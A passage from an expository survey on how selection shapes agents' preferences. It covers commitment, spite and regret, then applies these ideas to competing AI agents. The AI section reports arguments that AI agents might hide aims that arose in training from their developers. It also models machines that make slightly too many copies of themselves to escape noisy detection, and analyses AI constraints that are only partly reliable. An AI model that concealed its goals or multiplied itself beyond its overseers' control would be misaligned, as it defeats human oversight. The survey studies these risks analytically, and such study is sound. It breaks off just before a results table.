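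A weight of 0.10 is small, and by itself would lead someone to give only if the gift were worth more than ten times what it cost. If the weight reflects assortment in the past, people interacted with partners who were on average slightly less related than first cousins, for whom $k$ is one eighth. But neither experiment measured assortment, so the results support the existence of the motive but don't show that assortative matching produced it. The theorem also does not explain why most subjects disliked being behind, or why their moral weights differed so much. A stronger test would compare moral weights across societies that differ in how likely people are to deal with their own kind.

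### When agents choose their partners

People often choose whom to deal with, so their preferences can affect how assortative the matching is. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026), a pair of agents can agree on what each will do and can toss a coin to decide who takes which role. A set of matches is stable if everyone wants to keep their agreement and no two agents would both rather be with each other than with their current partners. Agents judge partners and agreements by their own preferences, and selection then acts on material payoffs. Wang and Wu call a type dominant if it earns on average at least as much as any competing type in every stable set of matches, however common either type is.

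Even when everyone can see everyone's preferences, payoff maximisers can earn less than other agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, they cannot agree to cooperate, because each would break the agreement. They end up paired with each other and earn 1 each. Agents who want the highest total payoff for the pair also end up paired with each other, but they cooperate and earn 3 each.

These efficiency-minded agents fail when the highest total payoff is split unequally. In the chore game, the total is highest when one partner works and gets 1 while the other rests and gets 3. An efficiency-minded agent doesn't mind always working, so it may stay with a partner who always rests. A payoff maximiser in that position would leave and find another dissatisfied worker, and the two would average 2 each by tossing a coin for the chore.

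Some games are a problem for both payoff maximisers and efficiency-minded agents. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the highest total payoff is 10, split 8 and 2 between the partners. Payoff maximisers earn only 3 each, while an efficiency-minded agent may keep accepting the 2. Agents that give their partner's payoff a fixed weight between zero and one do not avoid the problem, because for every such weight there is some game in which that type does worse than another.

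Wang and Wu identify two kinds of agent that are dominant in every game of this sort. One values its own payoff only when the pair achieves the highest possible total, and otherwise gets no satisfaction. The other values the pair's total only when its partner is of its own type. An agent of the first kind that gets less than half the highest total can leave and split that total equally with another like itself. Agents of the second kind pair up with each other, so if one accepts a poor share, another of the same type gets the rest. Both kinds average at least half the highest total, and no competing type can average more.

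If agents cannot see each other's types, only the kind that cares about its own type remains dominant. In one example, an agent that values its own payoff under the efficiency condition earns 2 and its partner earns 4. The agent could leave for someone who looks like itself and toss a coin for the better role. If the new partner is its own type, it would earn 3 on average, but a different type might take the better role regardless of the toss, leaving the agent with an average of only 1. The agent is therefore better off staying if fewer than half of the candidates are of its own type. An agent that gets no satisfaction from partners of other types has nothing to lose by leaving, so even a small chance of finding its own type is enough reason to leave.

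Such agents resemble the newcomers in the secret handshake, but they can succeed without being able to tell each other's types, because the matching process sorts them. The result therefore depends on two assumptions about that process: agents can look for a new partner without any loss, and they correctly understand what each group of similar-looking agents is like. An impostor that defected on its partners would therefore lose them. The result gives little reason to expect cooperation where agents meet only once and their conduct remains unknown.

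Learners who combine efficiency with protection against a bad deal can also succeed without partner choice. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* examined learners who try to raise the joint payoff when payoffs are nearly equal, and otherwise try to make them more equal. In a repeated gift game with $b=2$ and $c=1$, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 per cent of simulations. When a selfish learner was paired with a learner of this other kind, most pairs cooperated. Selfish learning had the advantage only if learning rules changed about as fast as strategies did.

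### When only a few compete

In a small population, agents can do better than others by hurting them more than themselves, as the avengers in Huck and Oechssler's small groups did. Mark Schaffer showed in 1988 how this changes which strategies are stable. In 1989 he applied the idea to Friedman's claim about firms, arguing that when firms are large enough to affect each other's profits, those that maximise profit are not necessarily the ones that survive.

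Suppose one of $N$ agents pays $c$ to inflict a loss of $h$ on whomever it meets. The other $N-1$ agents lose $h/(N-1)$ on average, so the spiteful agent comes out ahead of them if

$$\frac{h}{N-1}>c.$$

With $h=3$ and $c=1$, spite is an advantage among two or three agents but not among more. The condition is Hamilton's with the signs reversed. A lone spiteful agent can never meet another spiteful agent, while the rest can meet their own type, so $k$ is effectively $-1/(N-1)$. In a large population this is close to zero, and the advantage of spite disappears.

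In the duopoly where the price is $12-q_1-q_2$ and production costs nothing, each firm has only one rival. If the firm with the higher profit survives, what matters to firm 1 is the difference

$$\pi_1-\pi_2=(12-q_1-q_2)(q_1-q_2).$$

For any given $q_2$, this is highest when $q_1=6$. Two firms that maximise the difference therefore produce 6 units each, the price falls to zero, and neither earns anything.

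A firm that was committed to high sales also produced 6 units in this market, but for a different reason, as the profits show:

| Situation | Profit of firm 1 | Profit of firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both produce 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Firm 1 produces 6, firm 2 stays at 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Firm 1 produces 6, firm 2 cuts back to 3 | 18 | 9 |
| Both produce 6 | 0 | 0 |

If firm 2 doesn't know firm 1's objective and keeps producing 4 units, firm 1 gives up 4 of its own profit to lower its rival's by 8, which is spite. If firm 2 sees firm 1's objective and cuts back, firm 1 earns more than it would have as a profit maximiser. This commitment effect would benefit firm 1 even if selection were based on a comparison with thousands of firms in other markets.

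The two mechanisms favour opposite traits when firms compete on price. In the earlier market where each firm sells 4 units plus the amount by which the other's price exceeds its own, commitment favoured soft firms, and selection led both to charge 8 and earn 32. A firm that maximises the difference between its profit and its rival's charges 2, whatever its rival charges. Against a rival that charges 4, it earns 12 and the rival earns 8, although each would have earned 16 if both had charged 4. When both firms charge 2, they earn 8 each. Whether selection makes firms in such a market soft or aggressive therefore depends on whether it favours firms mainly for out-earning their direct rival or for out-earning firms elsewhere.

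When there are few agents, they may be able to work out each other's hidden preferences. If there are only two firms and one knows that the other loves selling, it knows whom it faces. Alger reports a milder version of this effect from Ok and Vega-Redondo's work. In a small population, a single newcomer noticeably changes the mix of types that payoff maximisers expect to meet. The payoff maximisers change their behaviour in response, and in many games this makes them unstable.

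Producing more than the others remains an advantage when more firms join the market. All the firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. If ten firms compete in the market above and selection compares them only with each other, output is stable when they produce 12 units in total and the price is zero. The difference from profit maximisation is much smaller than in the duopoly, because ten profit maximisers would already have brought the price down to 1.09.

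Adding separate markets weakens spite much faster, as the earlier example of firms competing in separate pairs showed. How objectives spread determines whether selection acts within each market or across markets. Hurting a direct rival is an advantage if firms copy the more profitable firm in their own market. But if investors move their money to the markets with the highest returns, a pair of firms that have driven their price to zero will attract none.

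## Are the selected agents irrational, or do they coherently pursue other goals?

The agents in the main theorems have unusual goals but pursue them consistently. An agent has coherent preferences if its choices maximise the expected value of one utility function, which is the average of the numbers the function assigns to outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues, the utility function is the material payoff plus a distortion. Dekel and colleagues allow any utility function, but their agents still maximise its expected value. Both results therefore support the claim that selection can favour agents with goals other than payoff, but not the claim that it favours agents with no consistent goal.

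An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would have no consistent goal. It would pay a small sum for each swap and end up with what it had at the start. The avenger ranks fighting above yielding, which a payoff maximiser would not do, but its preferences are consistent because they contain no such cycle.

### Unusual tastes and false beliefs

In the quantity duopoly, a firm that believes demand is 15 when it is really 12 behaves exactly like one that places an extra value of 3 on each sale, so nobody could tell them apart by watching this market.

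A choice outside the market could distinguish the sales lover from the optimist. Suppose the firm has produced 6 units and its rival 3, and a trader offers to buy all of the firm's output at 4 a unit before the market opens. The sales lover knows the market price will be 3, so it accepts and earns 24 instead of 18. The optimist expects a price of 6 and refuses.

The optimist's preferences are coherent too, because an agent can maximise expected utility with false beliefs. But it wants profit and has just turned some down, so it fails by its own standard. The sales lover also gives up profit at times, but it gets something it values in return. Good evidence about demand would change what the optimist produces but not what the sales lover produces. Even so, the evidence might reduce the optimist's profit. If its rival learned that the optimist had corrected its beliefs, both would produce 4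 units and the former optimist's profit would fall from 18 to 16.

### A cooperator with no room for doubt

The type that sustains cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when all preferences are visible is also odd because its preferences can make cooperation weakly dominated, meaning that defecting is never worse and sometimes better. For example, it might value mutual cooperation at 3, cheating a cooperator also at 3, mutual defection at 1 and being cheated at 0. If it were 99 per cent sure that its partner would cooperate, it would expect 2.97 from cooperating and 2.98 from defecting, so it would defect.

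In equilibrium the agent is completely sure, so cooperating maximises its expected utility. Its preferences are coherent, but its choice is incautious, because the slightest doubt would make another choice better.

### Preferences outside expected utility

Von Widekind (2005), in *Evolution of Non-Expected Utility Preferences*, asked what happens in the model of Dekel and colleagues if agents need not maximise expected utility. His agents can still compare any two options, and their rankings contain no cycles. He also imposed two technical conditions to ensure that every pair of types has an equilibrium. When preferences are always visible, stable outcomes must still be efficient, but every symmetric game with two actions now has a stable outcome.

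The earlier chore game, where a lone worker gets 1 and the partner who rests gets 3, had none. Incumbents who tossed coins averaged 1 with each other, but they were equally willing to work every time, and newcomers could exploit that willingness.

Von Widekind replaces these incumbents with agents that no newcomer can overtake. They rest against anyone who doesn't toss a fair coin. Against a coin-tosser, they are content to work with any probability up to one half. If they work with probability $z$, a coin-tossing newcomer averages $0.5+z$ from them, which is at most 1. A newcomer who always works also gets 1, but gives the incumbent 3.

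These agents' preferences violate expected utility theory. Against a coin-tosser, they are indifferent between resting and tossing a coin to decide whether to work, yet they would not choose to work every time. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between resting and tossing the coin would also be indifferent between resting and always working. Still, these agents do not seem confused, because they behave like people who will do their share of a chore and no more. *Homo moralis* departs from expected utility in a similarly orderly way.

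So selection can favour agents outside expected utility theory when preferences are visible. The result shows which outcomes withstand newcomers, but not whether selection would reach them. It also leaves out some well-known alternatives to the theory, such as certain cautious agents who give extra weight to the worst outcomes. These agents never want to randomise, so two of them may have no equilibrium in which both behave the same way, and the model then makes no prediction.

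### One goal for many games

Real agents face many different games, and a distortion that raises their payoff in one may lower it in another. Suppose a firm meets profit maximisers who know its objective, competing on quantity in a share $w$ of encounters and on price in the rest. The formulas for the two markets give it an average profit of

$$16+(2w-1)\frac{4t}{3}-\frac{2t^2}{9},$$

where $t$ is the extra value it puts on each sale. The best fixed taste is $t=3(2w-1)$. If three-quarters of its encounters are over quantities, that is 1.5, and the firm earns 17.5 in those markets, 13.5 in the others and 16.5 on average. If the two kinds are equally common, the best taste is zero, and selection on this scale favours the profit maximiser. The theorem about "almost every" game treats each game separately, so it does not guarantee that one fixed taste will help across a varied life.

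A firm whose taste switched from 3 to −3 depending on the market would earn 18 in every market. A firm that always overrates demand by 3 would earn the same, so a single false belief can replace two opposite tastes.

In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) compared general ways of choosing across thousands of random symmetric games with two actions and payoffs from 0 to 10. Their agents cared about their own payoff, the sum of both payoffs, the difference between them, or regret. Regret is the difference between the best payoff an agent could have got against the other player's action and the payoff it did get. Some agents treated the other player's two actions as equally likely. Others formed no estimate and chose the action whose worst case was least bad.

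Minimising regret had the advantage when agents formed no estimate, as this game illustrates:

| Own choice | Payoff if other plays A | Payoff if other plays B | Worst payoff | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Two agents who judge each action by its worst payoff both play B and earn 2 each, while two who judge it by its worst regret both play A and earn 10 each. Over all the games, regret minimisers averaged 6.65 against agents who looked at the worst payoff, more than the 6.47 that those agents averaged against one another. Galeazzi and Franke proved that, when nobody forms an estimate, minimising regret is the only evolutionarily stable aim of the four.

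When an agent has an estimate, it makes the same choice whether it minimises expected regret or maximises expected payoff. The most it could have earned depends only on the other player's action, so subtracting that amount doesn't change which of its own actions is best. When agents lacked an estimate only 1 per cent of the time, minimising regret was still the only stable aim, but its advantage was about 0.001.

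Regret helps agents who cannot predict their opponents. It does not work through commitment, because no player in these games reacts to another's type. The rival it beats also wants payoff but plans only for the worst case. An agent who predicted the other player correctly and maximised its own payoff would do at least as well against that player as an agent guided by regret.

Minimising worst-case regret also comes closer to incoherence than anything in the main theorems. If the table gains a third option, C, with a payoff of 0 when the other player chooses A and 10 when the other player chooses B, the worst regrets become 9 for A, 8 for B and 10 for C. The agent then switches from A to B because of an option it doesn't choose. This behaviour never appears in games with only two actions, so the simulations could not show whether selection would act against it.

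### Rules that treat different games alike

An agent may also gain by refusing to distinguish between games. In *Rule Rationality* (2016), Heller and Winter studied agents who commit to the same action in several games, and whose opponents can see which games they group together. These agents may notice the differences between the games but follow a moral principle, a religious law or a company policy that makes those differences irrelevant.

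In one example, two players are equally likely to face either of these games:

| Own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, in both games | 9 | 0 |
| Defect, in the prisoner's dilemma | 9.5 | 1 |
| Defect, in the coordination game | 8.5 | 1 |

Players who choose separately in each game defect in the first, so they average only 5 even if they cooperate in the second. If both instead follow a single rule for both games, and defect against anyone who visibly does not, they can cooperate throughout and average 9. Defecting in both games against a cooperator would also average 9, so neither would gain by it.

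These players maximise their average payoff, subject to a rule, but an observer who saw only the prisoner's dilemma would conclude that they like cooperating for its own sake. When the games are equally frequent, they also share the fragile preferences of the cooperator described above, since cooperating is never better on average than defecting. If the coordination game came up 60 per cent of the time, defecting against a cooperator would yield 8.9 and cooperation would be strictly better.

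The commitment works only if others can see it. A player who secretly told the games apart would defect in the prisoner's dilemma and average 9.25. Heller and Winter note that if players can't see how others group games, the only equilibria are those in which everyone plays a best response in every game.

They also found an environment in which players cannot all treat each game separately in equilibrium. One player is tempted by a different action in each of two games. If that player distinguishes the games, the other expects to be exploited, and both get a payoff of 1. If the player visibly ignores which game it is, either tempting action will fail half the time, so playing fair is the best choice and both get 9.

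Grouping offers another explanation of equal splits in the ultimatum game. If people treat the game like a longer negotiation in which the responder could make a counteroffer, they may offer half in both and reject anything less. But selection need not favour this rule. In Heller and Winter's example, players who treat the two situations separately also get half the money on average.

Agents can group payoffs as well as games. In *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences*, Halpern, Heller and Winter (2022) found that in games where each player's action consistently helps or consistently harms the other, players treat each other better than in Nash equilibrium when they all lump some payoffs together. For example, someone who saw 9 and 9.5 as equal would have no reason to cheat a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma above.

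### Motives that make up for missing knowledge

People want food and sex for their own sake, not only for the offspring that result. Robson and Robalino explain that an individual has too few offspring to learn from their number which choices produce more of them, so inherited tastes have to guide those choices.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, worked out how strong such a taste should be. Their agent accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which accepting really changes its chance of success, $\delta$ its own estimate of that amount, and $y$ its taste for the option, measured in units of success. It accepts if $y+\delta>0$. The taste that serves it best satisfies

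$$E[\Delta\mid\delta=-y]=0,$$

so the agent should be indifferent exactly when the two choices are equally good on average.

In one of their examples, the chance of surviving after eating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent judges it correctly. The chance of surviving without eating is one in three, but the agent's estimate of it is pure noise. An agent that cares only about survival eats whenever eating seems safer, and survives half the time. The survival rate is highest, at 52.5 per cent, when the agent also values eating a third as much as survival. An agent that knew its chance of surviving without eating would need no taste for food, and would survive 55.6 per cent of the time.

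This mechanism works without a rival or an observer, but better information removes it. Once the agent knows the risks, its love of food leads it into mistakes. The avenger's taste for revenge, by contrast, helps only if others can see it, and it remains useful however well the avenger understands its situation. Samuelson therefore treats limits on information and computation as a separate line of research from the indirect evolutionary approach, in which every result depends on the value of commitment.

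Missing knowledge can also produce inner conflict. Samuelson and Swinkels consider a hunter who can judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but badly underestimates the risk of famine. A strong taste for meat would send him on hunts he rightly considers too dangerous, and a weak one would make him leave meat uneaten when it is already in front of him. He does better with a moderate taste and a dislike of seeing meat go uneaten. For the same reason, someone may prefer to have no cashews on the table, yet eat them if they are there, because resisting them is the least pleasant option.

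Whether such a person is coherent depends on what counts as an outcome. If only the food eaten matters, their preferences change with the menu. If "no cashews in sight" and "cashews resisted" are different outcomes, one utility function fits all their choices. An observer could use the same method to count the regret minimiser as coherent, or a firm that likes sales in one market and dislikes them in another. But the more finely the observer divides outcomes, the fewer choices count as incoherent.

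Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utility*, discuss evidence that people routinely overestimate how much satisfaction their choices will bring. They argue that this error may be useful when satisfaction adapts to past experience, because foreseeing the adaptation would distort an agent's incentives when choosing between present and future.

### Risks that everyone shares

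Selection can favour a departure from ordinary expected utility even when agents know all the probabilities and nobody reacts to anyone else. Samuelson traces this departure to the difference between risks that affect individuals separately and risks that affect everyone at once.

Suppose each member of one type of creature has 20 or 40 surviving offspring with equal probability, but all members have 20 in a bad year and 40 in a good one. Over one bad year and one good year, the type's numbers multiply by 800, or about 28.3 a year. Members of a second type have 19 or 39 offspring with equal probability, each independently of the others. This type's numbers multiply by 29 every year, so it takes over. Yet each of its members has chosen a gamble that looks worse on its own odds, because it yields one fewer offspring whether luck is good or bad.

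An agent that preferred more offspring to fewer and maximised the expected value of a function of its own offspring alone would not choose that way. The choice makes sense for an agent that also cares how others fare, because an offspring born in a bad year makes up a larger share of the next generation. Robson and Robalino conclude that selection produces ordinary expected utility when risks are independent, but may produce preferences that depend on other people's outcomes when risks are shared. They report experiments in which people treated the two kinds of risk differently, even though the shared risks affected only the people in the laboratory.

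## Would competition give AI agents goals other than their users' payoffs?

Competition could give AI agents goals other than their users' payoffs if the market for agents resembles the populations in the theorems. Suppose the available agents pursue different objectives, and people copy the ones that earn their users the most. Suppose also that these agents deal with others who react to them and can read their objectives, and that nobody can fake an objective or switch it off at the decisive moment. An agent that pursues something other than its user's payoff may then earn its user more than an agent that pursues exactly that payoff, and so become more common.

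Users would have no reason to complain about such an agent. A firm that uses one has delegated strategically, much like an owner who pays a manager a sales bonus. But users have reason to worry about agents that spread because they are good at getting copied, whatever they earn for anyone else. Selection arguments about AI have led to both conclusions, from different premises.

### Who decides which agents multiply?

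Developers already restrict their models in different ways, and users then add their own goals. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, note that OpenAI imposes some rules that neither developers nor users can override, and that Anthropic combines fixed "hard constraints" with behaviour that customers can adjust. Google lets developers choose how strictly to filter several kinds of harmful content, and xAI leaves more to the user.

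Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects competition to act on such differences. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught, or to risk getting caught when the fine is smaller than the profit. Hendrycks argues that the agent with the weaker constraint will generally do better, because it can behave just as well as the other and has more options. Less successful companies then copy it, and selection works fast because many generations of AI could pass within minutes. He concludes that the most influential agents will be selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less interpretable AIs is selfish, even if it only wants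 to please those people.

Having more options can hurt a competent agent only when others react to them. In the avenger game, the payoff maximiser was hurt by its freedom to yield. Ao and Wu make the same point about AI, noting that a constraint removes some of an agent's actions but can also change how others respond.

Boudry and Friederich raise a different objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that AI development resembles breeding more than natural selection in the wild. Hendrycks relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin proposed for natural selection: individuals differ, some kinds leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Dog breeding meets all three, yet it has produced many meek and obedient breeds, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. The result of selection therefore depends on who decides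 which individuals multiply, and for AI systems, developers, customers and regulators have made that decision.

Competition among breeders doesn't necessarily change this. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and regulators set standards. Boudry and Friederich add that AI companies borrow ideas from each other and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection typically works through small changes that pass from parent to offspring.

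Boudry and Friederich concede that breeders also produced fighting dogs, and that an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also concede that AI systems are harder to understand than aircraft, and harder to regulate because they have so many uses. Boudry and Friederich would expect the selfishness that Hendrycks predicts if AI systems ever copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money.

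A clever agent might also work out what its breeders are selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that an agent with such aims to hide is already selfish, so the objection presupposes the selfishness that selection was meant to explain. That is a fair point about where selfish aims come from, but aims that arose by accident in training could still survive selection if the agent hid them.

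The comparison with breeding weakens the claim that competition must produce selfish AI, but it gives less reason to expect that breeders will end up with agents that pursue their users' payoffs. A breeder who wants profit will pick an agent with some other goal if that agent is more profitable, and breeders can reject only the faults they detect.

### Can others read what an agent wants?

The commitment effect can help only agents that bargain, bid or set prices, and only if the other side knows their goals. It can't help an agent that proofreads letters, because that agent has no rival to influence.

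Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents that requires each agent to provide an "Agent Card" giving details such as its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card does not certify what the agent will refuse to do. Others can sometimes guess from an agent's style which model wrote its messages, but that does not reveal its user's instructions. Those instructions can differ from one task to the next, so a firm can use a soft agent in one market and an aggressive one in another. The firm can also change the instructions as soon as they become inconvenient, so they do not work as a commitment.

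Publishing an agent's principles helps only if others can check that it follows them. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, notes that Anthropic describes in considerable detail the constitution of its model Claude, a document of principles that should guide its behaviour. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that the model applies those principles to every important decision. An agent could have an admirable published constitution and ignore it, just as mimics can fake honesty or anger.

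In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing a move. Suppose both players in the earlier prisoner's dilemma submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Both get 3. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching, and the two programs form a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs that read each other can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what that player could guarantee alone.

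Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria that rely on comparing programs' texts "very brittle", because two programs that always act alike would defect against each other if their texts differed by a single space. They study programs that run their opponents instead, so that programs that act the same are treated the same.

Such a program needs some way to stop, since two programs that each waited for the other's answer would run forever. For example, it can cooperate 5 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulate how the other program would respond to it and copy that move. Two such programs always cooperate, after a chain of twenty runs on average. A program that always defects gets a payoff of 4 against one of them one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, or 1.15 on average. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information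 Disclosure* extends this approach to players with private information, whose programs can also reveal that information under set conditions.

Each player in these models wants only its own payoff and submits a program that others can rely on. Full legibility would therefore let users get the benefits of a distorted objective without giving their agents one. Today's AI agents are not legible in this way. A language model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read like an ordinary program. To simulate an agent, a rival would need its model, instructions and memory, and few users would hand these over.

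### An AI that can only cooperate

A constraint is easier to disclose than a whole program. Ao and Wu apply the indirect evolutionary approach to users who choose between a constrained AI, which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, which does whatever its user prefers. Users meet in random pairs, see which AI the other has chosen, and play a prisoner's dilemma. In their numerical example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

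There are two types of user, and nobody can observe which type a user is. Selfish users want the highest payoff. Conditional cooperators value mutual cooperation at 6, which is its payoff of 3 plus a bonus of 3. If a conditional cooperator expects the other side to cooperate with probability $q$, cooperating is worth $6q$ to her and defecting is worth $5q+(1-q)$, so she cooperates only if $q$ is at least one half. Without the constrained AI, cooperation therefore requires conditional cooperators to make up at least half of the population. If they make up less than half, everybody defects and earns 1.

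The constrained AI lets a cooperator prove what she will do. Suppose nobody uses it yet, and cooperators make up a share $x$ of the population. When she meets another cooperator, adopting it turns mutual defection into mutual cooperation, which she values at 6 instead of 1. When she meets a selfish user, she gets 0 instead of 1. She gains on average if

$$5x>1-x,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad x>\tfrac16.$$

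Not every cooperator adopts it even then. A cooperator with an unconstrained AI also cooperates when she meets a constrained one, so once enough others have adopted it she gets much of the benefit without the risk. For $x$ between one sixth and one half, adoption settles where the two choices are equally good to her, at $5x(1-m)=1-x$, where $m$ is the share of cooperators who use the constrained AI. Selfish users never adopt it in equilibrium. These are the resulting material payoffs:

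| Cooperators in the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Average payoff to cooperators | Payoff to selfish users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 16.7% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 40 per cent cooperators, both types earn more than the payoff of 1 they would get without the constrained AI. But selfish users gain more, because they earn 5 whenever they meet it, so payoff-monotonic selection reduces the share of cooperators. As cooperators become rarer, fewer of them use the constrained AI, and at 20 per cent cooperators earn less than they would if the AI did not exist. The decline stops when their share reaches one sixth, where nobody uses the AI and everyone defects again. Without the AI, the share of cooperators would have stayed at 40 per cent, because everyone would have behaved alike and earned the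 same payoff.

The evolving preferences here are those of human users. They probably change much more slowly than AI products do, so developers could replace the constrained AI many times before the erosion went far.

The same payoffs also suggest what might happen if AIs spread according to the payoffs they brought. If 40 per cent of users are still cooperators, and users of both types copy whichever AI brings the higher material payoff, the constrained AI spreads when it is rare, because its users average 1.2 and everyone else earns 1. It stops spreading at one seventh of all users, where selfish users exploit it often enough that users of either AI average about 1.46. Competition for profit can therefore sustain an AI that refuses a profitable betrayal, provided that more than a third of users are willing to return its cooperation.

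### Constraints that others miss, break or insist on

Ao and Wu also let each user see the other's AI only with probability $\rho$. The share of cooperators at which the constrained AI disappears then rises from $1/6$ to $1/(6\rho)$, as long as $\rho$ is above one third. At $\rho=0.8$ it is 21 per cent. A constraint that the other side does not see cannot bring any extra cooperation, but still exposes the user to defectors. Users therefore abandon the AI earlier, and more cooperators survive.

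Making the constraint slightly unreliable has the opposite effect. Suppose it fails 10 per cent of the time, leaving the user free to choose. Other cooperators still cooperate when they see the constrained AI, because it will probably cooperate too, and its user can occasionally defect against them. This makes the AI more attractive, so users keep it until the share of cooperators in the population falls to 15.5 per cent. A developer who wants customers might prefer a slightly unreliable constraint to a perfect one. The avenger likewise deterred others just as effectively even though it sometimes yielded.

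The result can change if users may refuse to deal with each other. Suppose both get 0.2 when either refuses. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who has not. Selfish users accept the constraint because they would otherwise have no partners, so everybody earns 3 and cooperators stop losing ground. But selfish users still do better in other equilibria, which in this example exist whenever cooperators make up more than about 12 per cent of the population. The right to refuse therefore protects cooperators only if users expect one another to use it against unconstrained AIs.

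### Machines that build machines

So far, users have known what they were choosing. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024), agents can spread without earning their users anything extra. Each firm buys electricity to run one machine. The machine's software determines how many new machines, $h$, it makes before using any remaining capacity to produce consumer goods. Every new machine carries a copy of the same software. People still control the electricity, so they can turn any machine off.

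Production uses up the old machines, so the economy needs one new machine for each old one. Efficient software therefore has $h=1$. If a copying error produces a few machines with $h=1.01$, and they get as much electricity as the others, their number grows by 1 per cent a period while the others only replace themselves.

If buyers can read the software, each version can have its own price. Suppose versions with $h$ above 1 have a price of zero. A firm that owns such a machine would lose money by making extra copies, so it buys too little electricity for the machine to make more than one copy. The efficient outcome is then stable. Transparency makes this possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every version sold at the same price, the self-promoting ones would spread even though buyers could identify them.

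If buyers cannot tell versions apart, all machines sell at one price and get the same electricity. Software with $h$ above 1 then spreads. In the only stable outcome, machines make only machines, and people have no consumer goods.

Ely and Szentes consider an intermediate case the most realistic. Buyers see a noisy report of how many machines the seller's machine has made, and the price depends on that report. If the error never exceeds $a$, reports about efficient machines lie between $1-a$ and $1+a$, so a higher number exposes a misaligned machine. Assume the harshest response, in which buyers scrap all its copies. If $G(z)$ is the probability that the error is at most $z$, software that makes $h$ copies still multiplies each period by at least

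$$h\,G(1+a-h),$$

the number of copies times the chance that the report looks normal.

For example, suppose that errors in the reports range up to 0.1 in either direction, becoming steadily rarer towards those limits, and that buyers scrap the copies made by any machine that is exposed. A machine that makes 5 per cent too many copies is exposed an eighth of the time, and machines of this type die out. A machine that makes 1 per cent too many is exposed only 0.5 per cent of the time, so its type grows by almost 0.5 per cent a period and doubles in about 140 periods. Halving the excess halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the risk of exposure to a quarter, so a small enough excess always succeeds. If reports are more precise, the excess must be smaller to succeed. Ely and Szentes prove that with any noise of this kind the efficient outcome is unstable, and the only stable outcome again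 has no consumer goods.

The proof requires the largest errors to be very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, buyers would detect a machine with 1 per cent too many copies 5 per cent of the time, and could keep its kind from spreading by scrapping its copies. Real measurement errors seldom stop so abruptly, so the assumption seems reasonable. I find the final collapse less convincing as a prediction, because nobody in the model reprograms a machine and buyers judge each machine by a single report. A buyer who could trace a machine's ancestry could average many reports and notice even a small excess.

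The firms in this economy are breeders in one sense, because they choose which machines to buy and run, and they want only profit. But they do not control the code that goes into the next machine. Boudry and Friederich distinguish domesticated AI from feral AI by whether breeders control its reproduction, and this model suggests that AI can become feral when breeders lose only a little of that control.

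### Who uses the information?

Transparency lets distorted goals spread in commitment models, whereas in the machine economy it can stop them from spreading. The difference lies in who has the information and what they do with it:

| Agent | Who sees its goal or constraint | Their response | If they cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that likes to sell | Its rival | Produces less | The taste for selling lowers profit |
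| Constrained AI in Ao and Wu | The other user | Cooperates, if a conditional cooperator | Nobody has a reason to adopt it |
| Self-promoting machine in Ely and Szentes | Its buyer | Pays less and supplies less electricity | It spreads |

A law that made AI agents disclose their objectives to everyone would therefore help buyers avoid agents that promote themselves, but it would also help firms make commitments that their rivals can see. In the earlier price-setting duopoly, visible objectives evolved until both firms charged twice as much. Disclosing objectives only to an agent's own user would avoid that problem, but it would also prevent useful commitments, such as a promise to cooperate.

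### Farms run by language models

Chassang observed a population of language-model agents under selection. Each of 100 farms grows barley or hops and needs a partner with the other crop to brew beer. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna manages each farm according to the farm's constitution, a short list of written principles. In every round, the model picks a seed, decides whether to trade with a partner whose constitution it can read, and divides the beer between humans and the farm's expansion.

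Forty farms then close. Existing farms win new ones with probabilities proportional to what they invested in expansion, and each new farm inherits the constitution of the farm that won it. Managers also revise their constitutions after each round, and one time in four the model first rewrites one randomly chosen principle from scratch.

Material payoff here is expansion, and giving beer to humans is a distortion that reduces it. Humans do nothing in return, so generosity alone brings no commitment effect. Generosity can survive only if other farms refuse to trade with selfish ones. In Chassang's theory, farms must also refuse partners that do not check their own partners. Otherwise, as long as everyone shares, a farm that shares but never checks does as well as one that checks, so checking can disappear and selfish farms can then spread.

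Chassang started populations with four different constitutions and ran each ten times for 100 rounds. These are the averages:

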